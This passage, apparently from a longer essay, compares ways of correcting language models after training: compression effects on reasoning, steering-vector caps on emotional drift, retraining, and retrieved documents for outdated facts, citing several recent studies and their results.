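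A model may also have to run on fewer resources after training. People often compress models to run on cheaper hardware by storing their weights less precisely, which makes them slightly different from the models that training produced. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), heavy compression of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model lengthened its reasoning by about a third and lowered its average accuracy from 48.5% to 37.8%. Making words associated with overthinking less probable then shortened the reasoning by 23% and raised accuracy by 1.9 points.

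The same penalty raised the uncompressed model's accuracy by 2.1 points, so compression can't be the only reason it helps. However, about four fifths of that gain came from one of five tests, while the compressed model improved by 1.4 to 2.5 points on every test. This is some evidence that compression had upset a balance that training had set reasonably well. The penalty acts on word probabilities rather than activations, but the question of why training hasn't already done the same thing still applies.

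### Retraining

Developers may correct a mismatch themselves before an edit is worth making. Lambert notes that developers can add something new to a model most quickly in the later stages of training, which are faster and cheaper than the earlier ones. If the addition succeeds, they often move it into earlier stages. A steering vector fits only the model it came from, so an editor would have to compute a new vector and repeat the tests for side effects with each new release.

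This is a strong objection to a permanent cap on emotional conversations. Once developers know about the drift, they can train against it, and a model that has learned when to be warm and when to be firm should do better than one with a fixed threshold. But Lambert doubts that training a model's character is enough to stop the drift, and capping doesn't require retraining. A cap may be most useful as a temporary measure, or for people who run a model that its developers no longer update.

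The objection is weaker for facts. *LLMLagBench* (2025) points out that major updates are rare and that each release contains no information about anything after a fixed date. Retraining replaces one set of outdated facts with another, so a particular error may not last long, but there will always be others.

### Prompts and documents as alternatives

A prompt or a retrieved document can supply a new fact without changing the model. The fact affects only answers the model gives with it in context. Anyone can remove it if it proves wrong, which is easier than reversing any method of rewriting facts in the weights. When Ahmed and colleagues gave four models an up-to-date document, the models followed it in 97% to 100% of trials.

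But models also followed outdated documents. The same researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly by itself and added a genuine document that was no longer valid. Without any instruction to trust the document, Llama 3.1 8B then got 30% of the medical questions wrong and Qwen2.5 7B got 37% wrong. Telling the models to follow the document raised these figures to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

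In another test, the researchers kept the old document and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. This had little effect on the answers. Stating in a sentence when the old advice had stopped applying worked much better. Qwen2.5 72B then switched from the old answer to the new one in all 50 test cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47. Whoever maintains the documents therefore has to know which ones have expired, and someone editing the weights would need much the same knowledge.

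Where the information goes can also matter. In a follow-up test by Phan and Nguyen, 10 of 12 models answering without reasoning still gave only the old province 68% to 100% of the time when today's date was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). When eight models could reason and the date was in the question itself, seven never gave only the old province.

Documents are also less effective when the model has to do more than repeat a fact. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to write programs using 270 functions that software libraries had added, changed or replaced after the models' training. Among the programs that adopted the change at least partly, 43% ran when the prompt contained a short description of it, and 66% ran when it contained full documentation. Asking the models to reason and check their work raised success by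 about 11 more points. Many failures came from using the new function incorrectly, so the old knowledge was not the only obstacle. The models were mostly from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would probably do much better.

For emotional conversations, a reminder in the prompt is the obvious alternative to capping. Lu and colleagues compared capping with no intervention, so their results don't show whether a reminder would work as well. A reminder might be less dependable, because the harmful prompts in their main test work by giving the model new instructions about its character.

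The kind of internal measurements an edit uses can also help decide when to look something up. Elbadry and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognize questions whose answers had changed since training. Given one such question and one whose answer hadn't changed, the probe ranked them correctly 83% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. Methods based on the model's uncertainty did about as well as guessing, because the models gave outdated answers as confidently as correct ones. A model has no information about events after its training, so the probe presumably detects signs that an answer was likely to change. When the researchers retrieved documents only for the questions the probe flagged, the system was about as accurate as existing methods and needed fewer searches. The correction came from documents added to the model's ordinary input, not from an edit to its internals.
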